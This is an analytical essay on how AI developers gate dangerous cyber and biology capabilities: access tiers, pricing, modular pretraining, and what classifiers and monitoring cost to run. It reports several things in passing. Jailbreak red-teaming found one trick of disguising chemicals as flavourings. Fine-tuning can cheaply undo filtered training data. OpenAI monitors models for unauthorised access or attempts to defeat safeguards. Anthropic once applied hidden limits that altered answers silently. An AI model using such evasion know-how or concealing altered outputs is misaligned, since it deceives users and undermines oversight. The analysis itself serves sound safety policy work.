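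OpenAI tested how often each model completed requests for advanced work such as bypassing a login or gaining extra privileges on a computer. Sol completed 1.5% of the requests with its normal safeguards and 2.0% through Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%, and its predecessor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, completed 57.3%. Switching off the outer safeguards made almost no difference because Sol itself still refused nearly all of the requests.

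The test measures whether a model complies, not how well it does the work. On other measures the two models are closer. GPT-5.6-Cyber was better at turning known flaws into working attacks on one benchmark, but Sol with Daybreak Blue did best on a harder benchmark in its standard setting. Sol was also better at finding and reporting flaws. Much of what Red customers were buying was a model that would comply with their requests.

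OpenAI's experience complicates the claim that removable safeguards let a developer tune one model for every customer. OpenAI could easily lift the classifiers for Blue customers, but it had to produce a second set of weights for the customers who needed the most access. It made them by training a finished model further, which costs much less than training one from scratch. So at least one leading developer has found it worthwhile to maintain separate weights for a small, vetted market.

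Daybreak has grown since August, and access now depends on the model as well as the tier. OpenAI listed these arrangements in November 2026:

| Model | Ordinary customers | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
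| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, with separate approval |

Daybreak Blue customers therefore get nothing extra on OpenAI's strongest general models, though the company says it is working on reducing Astra's refusals for them. GPT-6 Cyber, released on November 5, has the most restricted access, and OpenAI classifies it as Critical for cybersecurity. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports a test of remote attacks in which GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks, while Astra through Daybreak Blue refused all of them.

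A customer cannot simply buy a higher tier. Individuals need a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key, and they can apply only for Blue. Red is for approved organisations. OpenAI states that a purchase or contract does not guarantee access, and it forbids customers to resell their access. The resale ban keeps dangerous abilities with the people OpenAI has checked. It would also help a seller that only wanted to charge different prices, because resale lets customers avoid the higher price. The ban alone therefore doesn't show why OpenAI adopted it.

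### What the higher tiers cost

Prices are better evidence. The table compares each restricted product with the closest public one, in dollars per million input and output tokens. The OpenAI figures come from price lists the company published in the autumn and, for GPT-6 Cyber, from a later list.

| Public product | Price | Restricted product | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $10 / $50 | Claude Mythos 5 | $10 / $50 |
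| GPT-5.6 Sol | $4 / $20 | GPT-5.6 Sol through Daybreak Blue | $4 / $20 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $4 / $20 | GPT-5.6-Cyber | $12.50 / $75 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | GPT-6 Cyber | $20 / $100 |

Neither company charges extra in these lists for lifting a safeguard, but OpenAI does charge more for a specially trained security model, GPT-5.6-Cyber. When it came out, it cost two and a half times as much as Sol, which was priced at $5 and $30 according to *Sol now costs over 20% less*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum. OpenAI cut Sol's price later in August, which widened the gap.

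This looks more like ordinary price discrimination. OpenAI built GPT-5.6-Cyber from Sol, so each token probably costs about the same to produce, and security researchers are willing to pay for the difference. Higher costs could still explain part of the price gap, since OpenAI has to recover the cost of the extra training and vetting from far fewer customers. The pattern is weaker in the life sciences, where GPT-6 Rosalind, a restricted model for approved biology research, costs $10 and $50, the same as Astra.

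Customers therefore pay the premium for a model with a separate set of weights, which is the costly alternative in the argument about incentives. A developer that kept hacking skills out of its public model could also sell a security model at twice the price, if it could make one cheaply enough.

### Revenue and the needs of defenders

*OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026, Fortune) reports that OpenAI regards sales for defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue, and that Dali Rajic, its new chief revenue officer, has them among his main priorities. This is the most direct evidence that the cyber tiers matter commercially, but the article gives no sales figure, and OpenAI could call the market critical while it is still small. OpenAI is also setting up sales through other companies. The Next Web, citing Axios, lists Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike,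 Cisco and Palo Alto Networks among those that can put the models into their own security products and services.

Customers who can't get help from a guarded model may go elsewhere. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models in its response, but they refused. Forlini reports that it turned to an open-source Chinese model instead. Hugging Face was like a security firm in the example that would not pay even $30 for the restricted version. If many customers behave this way, tiers bring in revenue even at identical prices, because the developer keeps sales it would otherwise lose to a rival.

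Developers say they give some customers more access because defenders need it. OpenAI expects criminals to use AI for attacks at unprecedented speed and scale, and argues that trusted defenders have a shrinking period in which to prepare. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had been facing high refusal rates across the leading models. OpenAI has also used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two unknown flaws that an attacker could have combined in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web programs. Google has fixed the vulnerability that OpenAI reported.

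A developer would build much the same product whether it wanted to help defenders or make money from them, so the motive can't be inferred from the product alone. Prices are slightly better evidence, because a developer that cared only about defence would charge defenders as little as it could afford. Anthropic more than halved its price for defenders in June. OpenAI charges a premium for its security models, but The Vanguard USA, again drawing on TechCrunch, reports that the company is also using significant computing power to find and patch flaws in open-source software for free, and has announced a $1 billion initiative for people who protect power grids and water systems. Some security researchers say the limits on Daybreak Blue leave them worse off than attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed.

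Both motives probably apply, and each gives a developer a reason to keep the dangerous skill for some customers. But neither explains why the public version should also contain it, with a classifier blocking access.

### Training a model with parts that switch off

The main objection to the claim about customer tiers is that a developer can give customers different abilities without classifiers. It could train several models, each on data with different subjects filtered out. But training even one leading model is extremely expensive, and each combination of abilities the developer wants to sell would need its own model. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to get several versions from one training run.

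*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, July 2026) proposes gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM. During training, a computer compares the model's predictions with the real text and calculates changes to each weight, called gradients, that would improve the predictions. Normally every piece of text can change every weight, so knowledge of viruses spreads through the whole model. GRAM controls which weights each piece of text may change.

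A language model consists of many layers, and each contains a block of weights that does much of the processing. The researchers kept this block as a core and added several small modules beside it, one for each sensitive subject. In their main experiment each module was a tenth of the size of the core. The output of the block is

output = core(*x*) + *m*₁ · module₁(*x*) + *m*₂ · module₂(*x*) + …

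where *x* is what the block receives and each *m* is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off.

When the model trains on a virology paper, the core and the virology module both process the text. Training always updates the module but updates the core only some of the time (half the time in the main experiment), so most of the specialised knowledge collects in the module. When the model trains on ordinary text, training always updates the core. The system sometimes turns on a random module as well, so that the core learns to work properly with or without a module running.

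After training, the developer chooses which modules to run for each customer. A virologist gets the core and the virology module. A member of the public gets only the core, and the virology knowledge is mostly absent from its weights, so a jailbreak that gets past the model's refusals would be of little use.

Roland and colleagues first tested this on a model with 26 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories, with four story topics treated as sensitive. They then trained models with 800 million parameters on web text, code and scientific papers, with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. The Lisp module stood in for a company's private code. They scored each model by how much training an ordinary model would have needed to predict the same text equally well. A score of 1 matches an ordinary model trained on everything, and 0.6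 matches that model after 60% of its training.

On the stories, GRAM scored 0.95 on the sensitive topics it was supposed to keep, compared with 0.96 for separately filtered models. In one comparison, it scored 0.61 on a topic it was supposed to lose, compared with 0.65 for filtering. Even a filtered model scores above zero because it can predict much of any text from general knowledge of the language. On the realistic subjects, GRAM also roughly matched filtering in what it kept and what it lost.

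The researchers compared five profiles, or combinations of abilities: general knowledge alone, and general knowledge with each one of the four sensitive subjects. Filtering needed five training runs to produce them, while GRAM needed one. Because a developer can turn on any set of modules together, four modules allow 16 profiles from the same run, and performance on the retained subjects didn't suffer when all the modules were on. GRAM saves training runs only relative to filtering, since a developer that uses classifiers also trains just one model. It therefore removes the cost disadvantage of permanent limits but doesn't make them cheaper than safeguards.

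GRAM did better than filtering when the researchers left half the training data unlabelled. GRAM scored 0.60 on the subjects the model was meant to lose, and filtering scored 0.85. Once a module has begun to specialise in virology, unlabelled virology text seems to change that module more than it changes the core. This would be valuable in practice, because labelling is never perfect.

Roland and colleagues trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, keeping virology and removing the other three subjects. Larger models fell further behind on the removed subjects but lost little on what they kept. GRAM's results were close to those of filtering at every size. The trend is encouraging, but the researchers did only one run each at 2 billion and 5 billion parameters, and GRAM's virology score at 5 billion did not fit the pattern, a result they attribute to their settings.

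### How far modules could replace classifiers

The largest of these models is far smaller than the models Anthropic and OpenAI sell. Roland and colleagues have not tested GRAM at that scale, and they don't know how it would interact with the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They measured how well the models predict text, not whether the models can carry out tasks. They also tested resistance to fine-tuning with only about half a million tokens on the removed subject, and they expect that someone with much more data could recover part of that knowledge. They say the method would need significant engineering work and that leading developers may prefer to avoid the complexity.

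The most serious limit is that there may be no way to cleanly separate the skills a developer wants to remove from closely related ones it wants to keep. The experiment trained its cybersecurity module on academic security papers, so, like the filtering experiments, it did not try to separate attacking software from writing it.

Modules also divide knowledge by subject, whereas the companies' cyber tiers divide it by use. An ordinary OpenAI customer can ask for help reviewing and patching code but not for a working attack on it, although both tasks draw on much of the same knowledge. A classifier can at least try to tell the two apart by looking at the request. The case for modules is stronger in biology, as is the case for filtering, and most customers never need the dangerous knowledge. Fable 5's biology safeguards were also so broad that they made little use of a classifier's ability to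 distinguish between uses.

In a simpler method, the developer trains the core model on filtered data, then trains a small add-on, called an adapter, for each sensitive subject and reserves the adapters for vetted customers. In tests with a single subject switched on, the adapters matched GRAM and filtering, and training took the same computing power as one ordinary model. They worked less well when the researchers combined several, and the researchers think they might fall behind if the sensitive subject needed much more training. OpenAI built GPT-5.6-Cyber in a similar way from Sol, although Sol already had strong cyber skills.

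An earlier method, selective gradient masking, produces only two versions of a model from one training run. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Beyond Data Filtering*. They reserve a small part of an ordinary model for the sensitive subject instead of adding modules, and text labelled as sensitive can change only that part. When the model trains on text labelled as safe, they turn the reserved part off so that the rest learns to work without it. Text with no clear label can change any part of the model. After training, the developer can keep the complete model for trusted users and set the reserved weights to zero for everyone else.

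Shilov and colleagues used this method to remove Spanish from a model of 64 million parameters trained on English and Spanish stories, and biology from one of 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. In the Wikipedia model, it removed more biology than filtering did for the same loss of other knowledge. When retrained on biology text, the model needed 92 million tokens to catch up with an unfiltered one, as many as a strictly filtered model, while a model treated with a standard unlearning method needed only 13 million. The method also required about 5% or 6% more computing power to reach the same general knowledge.

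| | Selective gradient masking | GRAM |
|---|---|---|
| Where the sensitive subject goes | A reserved part of the ordinary model | Extra modules, one for each subject |
| Versions from one run | Two | Any combination of the modules |
| Largest model tested | 254 million parameters | 5 billion parameters |

Both projects are early research, and Shilov and colleagues present the use of two versions for different customers mainly as future work. But Anthropic almost certainly knows about the idea, since some of its researchers worked on both projects and the company supplied computing power for GRAM's scaling tests.

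If these methods work on large models, wanting to serve different customers would no longer be a reason to choose classifiers over leaving a dangerous ability out of the public product, but it would still be a reason to avoid a permanent limit. A developer that uses modules keeps the ability, can switch it on for a customer without retraining, and has to protect the modules from theft. The public would be safer from jailbreaks, but the company would still decide how many customers get the ability.

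Classifiers also have the advantage that a developer can change them after training a model. It has to choose modules before pretraining begins, when it may not yet know which abilities will turn out to be dangerous. For example, Anthropic had not trained its models for the task in the viral shell test and learned only by testing them that they had the skill. It could then respond by putting a broader classifier on the finished model.

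## The value of being able to loosen a restriction later

Developers rarely know at release how dangerous a new ability will be, so it helps to be able to change a restriction once they find out. A developer can adjust a classifier in a day, but a developer that filtered a subject out of the training data has to train the model on that subject to restore the ability. The fourth premise in the argument about incentives is that this difference makes guarding an ability more attractive than removing it. How much more attractive depends on how hard it is to restore a removed ability and on whether developers do loosen restrictions in practice.

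### Where the idea of option value comes from

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher brought the idea into environmental economics in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). They considered wild land that a planner could develop now or later. The planner can end preservation at any time but cannot realistically undo development. If the planner expects to learn more about the land's value, preserving it has an added benefit, because the planner can still act on the new information. An ordinary comparison of expected costs and gains leaves this benefit out. Arrow and Fisher showed that it exists even for a planner who doesn't mind taking risks.

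Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to companies in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). In one of their examples, a factory costs $1,600 to build and makes one widget a year, which sells for $200 today. Next year the price will either rise to $300 or fall to $100, with equal probability, and then stay there. At an interest rate of 10%, building now has an expected profit of $600. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises has an expected profit of $773 in today's money, so the freedom to wait is worth $173.

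Leaving land wild and restricting a model with a classifier are both valuable because they put off a step that is hard to undo. Removing a capability is such a step only if restoring it is expensive. Otherwise, removal keeps the choice open almost as well as a classifier does.

### A worked example

Suppose a capability has a 0.5 probability of proving safe to sell next year. If it does, it will be worth 100 to the developer, and otherwise it will be worth nothing. Guarding it until then has a net cost of *G*, which includes running the classifiers and the expected damage if they fail, minus anything vetted customers pay in the meantime. If the developer removes the capability instead, it saves *G* but must pay *K* to restore it.

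A developer that guards the capability expects 0.5 × 100 − *G*, or 50 − *G*. A developer that removes it will restore it next year only if it proves safe and *K* is below 100, so it expects 0.5 × (100 − *K*), or zero if *K* is 100 or more. Guarding is better when

*G* < 0.5 × min(*K*, 100),

where min(*K*, 100) is the smaller of the two numbers.

| Cost of restoring (*K*) | Expected value of removing | Guarding wins if *G* is below |
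|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 5 |
| 60 | 20 | 30 |
| 200 | 0 | 50 |

With *K* at 10, the developer should guard the capability only if a year of protection costs less than 5. Once *K* passes 100, further increases make no difference, because the developer would abandon the capability rather than restore it. The case for guarding is also weaker if the capability is less likely to prove safe. If that probability is 0.1, guarding has to cost less than a tenth of *K* or 100, whichever is smaller.

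*K* includes lost time as well as computing power. If the capability would earn its 100 evenly over a year and restoring it takes three months, the developer loses 25 from the delay alone. Speed may be the main advantage of a classifier, even for a developer that can retrain a model cheaply.

The example assumes that, whichever option it chooses, the developer learns whether the capability is safe. The developer may learn more by guarding the capability, since it can watch how people use the model and try to get round the safeguards. But a developer can learn some of this without selling the dangerous capability. When Anthropic announced its restricted model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it planned to test new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model first (*Project Glasswing*, 2026).

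### What it costs to restore a removed ability

No developer has published what it costs to teach a frontier model a subject that was filtered out of its training data. Rathi and Radford, who used token filtering to remove medical knowledge from small models, believe that a developer could do this reasonably efficiently, but that it would be quite expensive for an outside attacker. They therefore suggest giving the public the filtered model and restoring the subject in a copy for trusted users, which avoids training a second model from scratch.

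Their evidence for this is indirect. They trained models of up to 521 million parameters and varied when filtering began. Filtering that started 40% of the way through training was about ten times less effective, so most of the benefit comes from filtering early. They infer that a developer could add the withheld text afterwards with a modest amount of extra training. But the models in this test saw medical text first and filtered text later, while restoring an ability would reverse that order. The result shows that early exposure leaves a lasting ability, but not that late exposure can create one with little training.

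Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (October 2026) measured restoration directly, though in a different kind of model. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, they trained models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters to predict missing parts of proteins. Biologists use such models to estimate how a mutation will affect a protein. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at tasks involving viruses but hardly changed their performance on other proteins. The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the withheld sequences.

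The largest model regained its ability to predict viral proteins after 12 to 20 hours on one H100, a widely used AI chip, at a cost of $47 to $79. Models of every size recovered with no more than 1.4 billion tokens, under half a percent of the 315 billion used in pretraining. The restored models were slightly worse than before at predicting non-viral proteins, but this loss was small compared with the gain on viral ones.

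Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that an attacker who already had a suitable set of documents could undo the filter O'Brien and colleagues applied to a 6.9-billion-parameter language model for less than $100.

These figures are for an attacker who has the weights. They suggest an upper limit on the basic computing cost for a developer restoring its own model, because the developer could run the same fine-tuning and already has the withheld documents, sorted by its filter. An attacker has to find and prepare the data. This is easy for proteins, since most of the sequences are public, but assembling a good collection of dangerous laboratory methods could be much harder.

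A developer also has costs that an attacker can ignore. It needs a model that is good enough to sell and no worse at other tasks, so it would probably mix ordinary text into the extra training. It would then have to repeat its safety tests and perhaps some of the training that makes the model a useful assistant. These steps could easily cost more than the fine-tuning.

Nobody knows how the computing needed to restore a capability grows at frontier scale. In Maiwald and colleagues' protein models, larger models needed a larger share of their pretraining tokens to recover. Rathi and Radford found the opposite when they fine-tuned their filtered models on medical text. Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount of text, while Rathi and Radford gave larger models more. If restoration took half a percent of the computing for a $500 million training run, it would cost $2.5 million.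 That is a guess from small models, but even ten times as much could be affordable for a capability with a large market.

Restoring a model's biology knowledge after removing it probably takes little computing power and a moderate amount of effort once testing and delay are included, so the option value of a removable safeguard is smaller than the premise suggests. Restoring it would be even easier for developers that use modules, which let them switch a subject on without retraining.

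Cybersecurity is different because there is no separate collection of documents to withhold and later restore. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's hacking skills to its general strength in programming and reasoning, so removing them might mean making the model a worse programmer, and restoring them might mean training a better model. *K*, the cost of restoring the capability, could well exceed the capability's value, in which case the developer gets the full option value from guarding it instead of removing it.

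### How access to Anthropic's Mythos models widened

The clearest case of a developer loosening a restriction took nine weeks. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to eleven partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It planned to release similar models publicly once it had better safeguards.

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview, and that in early June the company expanded access to more than 200 companies and governments. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* said that neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built the safeguards needed for a wider release, and that making them both strong and precise was a major challenge.

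On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and called its safeguards robust enough. Its announcement suggests that they were strong but imprecise. Outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards on almost any request, although the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one. Anthropic conceded that the safeguards were imprecise but aimed to narrow the classifiers after launch, and Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* reports that the company expected fewer harmless requests to go to the weaker model over time. In releasing the safeguards before they were precise, Anthropic was relying on the value of being able to loosen them later.

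Anthropic then made the cyber abilities available to more vetted customers. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that the model was available in Claude Security, its security product, and would soon reach partners' tools. On October 6, Anthropic combined Project Glasswing with its older Cyber Verification Program, which had reduced the safeguards on its Opus and Sonnet models for approved security teams. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that the new programme gives all members access to Mythos 5.1 and moves former Glasswing members to the least restricted tier. Individual researchers can now apply for the lowest tier.

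Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic ran Claude Opus 5.5 on ten simulated cyber operations, five times each, with the safeguards set for different customers. With the public settings, the classifiers blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With the lowest tier of approved access, the classifiers blocked 46 attempts at some point, and the other four succeeded. With the middle tier, they blocked none, and the model completed 34. The lowest tier is meant for defensive work, so it unsurprisingly still blocked most of the simulated attacks.

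### Counting the changes in both directions

Developers also tightened restrictions during the same months. The table lists the main changes to access and safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI between June and December 2026.

| Date | Company | Change | Effect on customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic | Sells a Mythos-class model to the public, with classifiers | Looser |
| June 9 | Anthropic | Extends classifiers from weapons questions to most biology and chemistry | Tighter |
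| June 9 | Anthropic | Keeps data from Mythos-class models for 30 days | Tighter |
| June 10 | Anthropic | Replaces hidden limits on AI research with visible ones | Mixed |
| July | Anthropic | Gives Opus 5 less restrictive cyber classifiers than Fable 5 | Looser |
| August 10 | OpenAI | Lifts outer cyber safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol for Daybreak Blue customers | Looser |
| August 21 | Anthropic | Adds Mythos 5 to Claude Security | Looser |
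| October 6 | Anthropic | Opens Mythos models to more vetted defenders | Looser |
| By late November | OpenAI | Keeps standard safeguards on its newest models for Daybreak Blue | Tighter |
| November 24 | Anthropic | Starts a public beta that lets customers keep retained data in their own cloud | Looser |
| December 15 | Anthropic | Requires stronger account security for its lowest cyber tier | Tighter |

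Six changes loosened restrictions, four tightened them and one did some of each. The count is rough because it gives a change in login rules the same weight as the release of Fable 5, and because companies have more reason to publicise new access than new limits. Still, it shows that developers adjust safeguards in both directions.

OpenAI did not extend Daybreak Blue's reduced refusals to its strongest later models. One exception, according to OpenAI, is that Blue users in an organisation approved for the higher Red tier get fewer refusals on GPT-6 Astra and the GPT-6.1 models. A customer who stays in the same tier therefore gets less from OpenAI's best models than in August. OpenAI has also closed GPT-5.5-Cyber to new customers and will remove it from its API in February 2027, but this looks like an old product being retired, since OpenAI offers successors.

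Anthropic attached new conditions when it loosened several of its restrictions. The company requires members of its cyber programme to let it keep their data so that it can look for misuse, though some organisations are exempt. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), applicants to the lowest tier must replace their API keys, the codes that let software use the model, at least every seven days, and may not use long-lived keys at all after December 15. Anthropic relaxed one of its conditions in November, when, according to Kovacs's *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (2026), it began testing a system that looks for misuse while customers' conversations stay in cloud storage they control. A classifier is only one of several controls a developer can adjust, so the developer can relax it while tightening another.

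Developers have loosened the public safeguards on advanced hacking much less than the rules for vetted customers. In October, an unapproved user still could not get past the first prompt in Anthropic's test. So far, developers have used the ability to loosen restrictions mostly to give access to more people they have vetted.

### Why reversibility weakens a promise

A developer that can loosen a restriction for good reasons can also loosen it under pressure from a rival, a customer or a government. Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that giving up the freedom to retreat can be an advantage in bargaining, because people more readily believe a commitment that is hard to abandon. By this reasoning, the flexibility a developer values makes its promises less credible to others.

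Anthropic, for example, pledged in the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in 2023, to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. It dropped the pledge in the rewrite that took effect on February 24, 2026. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company reasoned that if a careful developer paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace.

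Anthropic's reason has some merit, because a pause by one company does little for the public if its rivals release equally dangerous models a few months later. But Anthropic also had rivals in 2023, when it made the promise, and a promise to stop is most useful when stopping would hurt the company's business. It withdrew the promise because of competition, which is the kind of pressure critics worry about. It did keep its commitment to maintain protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever its competitors do.

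Anthropic was still willing to wait after giving up the pledge. After its stock market listing, it postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*. Amodei described the delay as a precaution to improve the protection of model weights and the company's alignment standards, and no incident had prompted it. He said the company could extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. The share price rose 8% around the announcement, so investors do not seem to have reacted badly to the delay, though other news may explain the rise. Amodei chose this delay and can also end it. With a pledge, outsiders know beforehand what should trigger a pause and can object if the company carries on regardless.

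Customers have also obtained changes, in one case with a good result. Infobae's *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic launched Fable 5 with hidden limits on some requests about language-model research, which could alter an answer without the user being told. According to Infobae, which cites Wired, the aim was to stop competitors from using Fable 5 to build rival systems. After users complained about the secrecy, Anthropic withdrew the limits on June 10, admitted that hiding them had been wrong and promised to tell users when it blocked or rerouted a request.

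The expansion of Mythos access is harder to judge. Organisations lobbied for it in the same weeks that Anthropic's safeguards improved, and either would have led to a wider release, so an outsider cannot tell which mattered more. Governments can also push for wider access, although the best-known intervention of 2026 was a restriction, the US government's limit on Fable 5 in June.

### Whether removal would be a better promise

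Capability restraint can keep a company from giving in to a customer's request, because its model lacks the requested ability. But the strength of that commitment depends on *K*, the cost of restoring the ability, just as the value of guarding does. If restoring filtered biology takes a few million dollars and a few months, a developer gives up little by removing it, but can also restore it under serious commercial pressure. If restoration costs more than the ability is worth, the commitment is credible, but the developer has also given up the most.

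A restriction that is cheap to reverse still offers some protection if reversing it is slow. Retraining and retesting a model involves many people over weeks, which gives employees and outside evaluators time to object, whereas a single manager could authorise a classifier change in an afternoon. Filtering training data would therefore guard better against hasty decisions than against a deliberate change of strategy.

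The main argument for reversible restrictions is that developers set them before they know enough. For example, Anthropic placed a broad block on biology in Fable 5. If it had been unable to loosen the block later, it would have had to burden scientists permanently or start with a narrower block. A rule against loosening could therefore make developers less cautious at first. It also wouldn't help them tighten restrictions, as Anthropic had to do when its tests of Mythos-class models cast doubt on its earlier biology classifiers.

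Arrow and Fisher's reasoning only partly supports this. Their planner should be careful with steps that are hard to undo, and loosening a restriction for the public is often such a step, because a developer cannot take back what users have already learned. Vetted access is easier to correct than a general release, because the company knows who has it and reserves the right to narrow or withdraw it if it sees activity that violates its policies.

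A developer could keep much of the flexibility and still make a stronger promise by publishing in advance what evidence would justify loosening a restriction and letting an outside body check that evidence. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said it hoped to narrow the classifiers as soon as possible, but it did not set a false positive rate or a level of jailbreak resistance at which it would do so. Without such figures, outsiders have little basis for judging whether a later change fixed an overly broad restriction or gave in to pressure.

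## What classifiers and monitoring cost to run

A developer that keeps a dangerous ability in order to sell it has to guard it for as long as the model is on sale. The fifth premise of the incentives argument is that guarding it costs less than the developer gains. Safeguards use computing power, interrupt harmless work and, for some of the strongest models, require the developer to store customers' conversations. They can also fail, and in June 2026 a reported bypass led to the withdrawal of Anthropic's best models for more than two weeks.

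### The computing power that classifiers use

Inference means running a trained model to answer requests. A classifier adds to the cost of inference because it is also a model and has to process the same conversation.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the first generation of Anthropic's system. The researchers wrote lists of permitted and forbidden content, had a language model generate example conversations from them, and trained two classifiers on the examples. One classifier reads the user's request, and the other reads the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through. Both were versions of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, and guarded the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In automated tests on chemical weapons, the guarded system blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts, while the unguarded model blocked 14%. The researchers estimated from a sample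 of real customer queries that the classifiers raised the cost of inference by 23.7%.

A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reduced that computing overhead in stages in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Attackers had learned to disguise answers, for example by having the model refer to chemicals as food flavourings, so the team first built a single classifier that reads the answer together with the request. It was harder to fool but used 50% more computing power than the older pair of classifiers. The team then put a smaller classifier in front, which checked everything and passed only suspicious conversations, about a tenth of the traffic, to the larger one.

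Finally, they replaced the smaller classifier with a linear probe. As a model writes each token, it produces long lists of internal numbers called activations. A probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds up the results to estimate how likely the conversation is to be harmful. The model has already calculated the activations, so the probe needs very little extra computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with only 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion.

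The saving follows from a simple formula. If every conversation gets a first check and some get a second, then

cost of screening = *c*₁ + *e* × *c*₂,

where *c*₁ is the cost of the first check, *c*₂ is the cost of the second and *e* is the share of traffic that goes on to the second. Let *c*₂ be 1. The smaller classifier cost about a third as much as the larger one, so the design with two classifiers cost 0.33 + 0.10 × 1, or 0.43. With the probe, *c*₁ is close to zero and *e* is 5.5%, so the cost is about 0.055. That is roughly an eighth of the earlier figure, which matches the reduction the researchers report.

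### What each percentage is a share of

The 3.5% overhead that Cunningham and colleagues list for the final system is relative to the older classifiers, not the guarded model. If the older classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of inference, the new ones add about 0.8%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra cost at roughly 1% for traffic to Claude Opus 4.0. Opus 4.0 was one of the company's most expensive models, so the same classifier would add a larger percentage to the cost of serving a cheaper one.

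Amodei writes in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that classifiers against biological weapons account for close to 5% of total inference costs in some of Anthropic's models. He does not specify which models or which generation of classifier. He says the classifiers reduce the company's margins, and he worries that some developers will remove theirs to save money.

OpenAI's figure of roughly 20% covers a different activity, the monitoring of training runs and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. Since August 7, it has also covered all use of Astra with tools.

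| Source | Published figure | Percentage of what | Extra cost on top of running the model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | 23.7% | Cost of running the unguarded model | 23.7% |
| Cunningham and colleagues | 3.5% | Computing used by the older classifiers | About 0.8%, if those added 23.7% |
| Anthropic | Roughly 1% | Computing for Opus 4.0 traffic | Roughly 1% |
| Amodei | Close to 5% | Total inference cost of some models | About 5% |
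| OpenAI | Roughly 20% | The inference computing it monitors | Roughly 20%, on monitored work only |

The Anthropic figures are for classifiers that screen for help with weapons. Fable 5's classifiers also cover cybersecurity and most of biology and chemistry, and Anthropic's announcement gives no figure for their computing overhead. It could well be higher than 1%, but even 5% would be a modest expense for a model that sells at $50 per million output tokens.

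The cheaper system may also be stronger, but that is less certain. Cunningham and colleagues had outsiders attack it for an estimated 1,736 hours, and in about 198,000 attempts they found one serious weakness. Attackers had found 13 in 695,000 attempts against the older system. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would find between three and four weaknesses on average, with about a 12% chance of finding at most one. The test is therefore good evidence that the new system is no weaker, but only suggestive evidence that it is stronger.

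### Why OpenAI's monitoring costs so much more

OpenAI also starts with detectors that read a model's activations at every token. When they find something suspicious, they pass it to automated investigators, which use far more computing power. The investigators examine the model's actions, written reasoning and whole sequence of activity for signs of unauthorised access, data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. Judging whether a thousand commands went beyond what a model was allowed to do is much harder than judging whether one answer describes how to make a poison.

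The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the overhead falls on internal research and that OpenAI will not pass it on to customers. OpenAI has not disclosed what share of its computing it monitors. If that share were 25%, the overhead would equal 5% of the company's total computing, and if it were 2%, the overhead would equal 0.4%.

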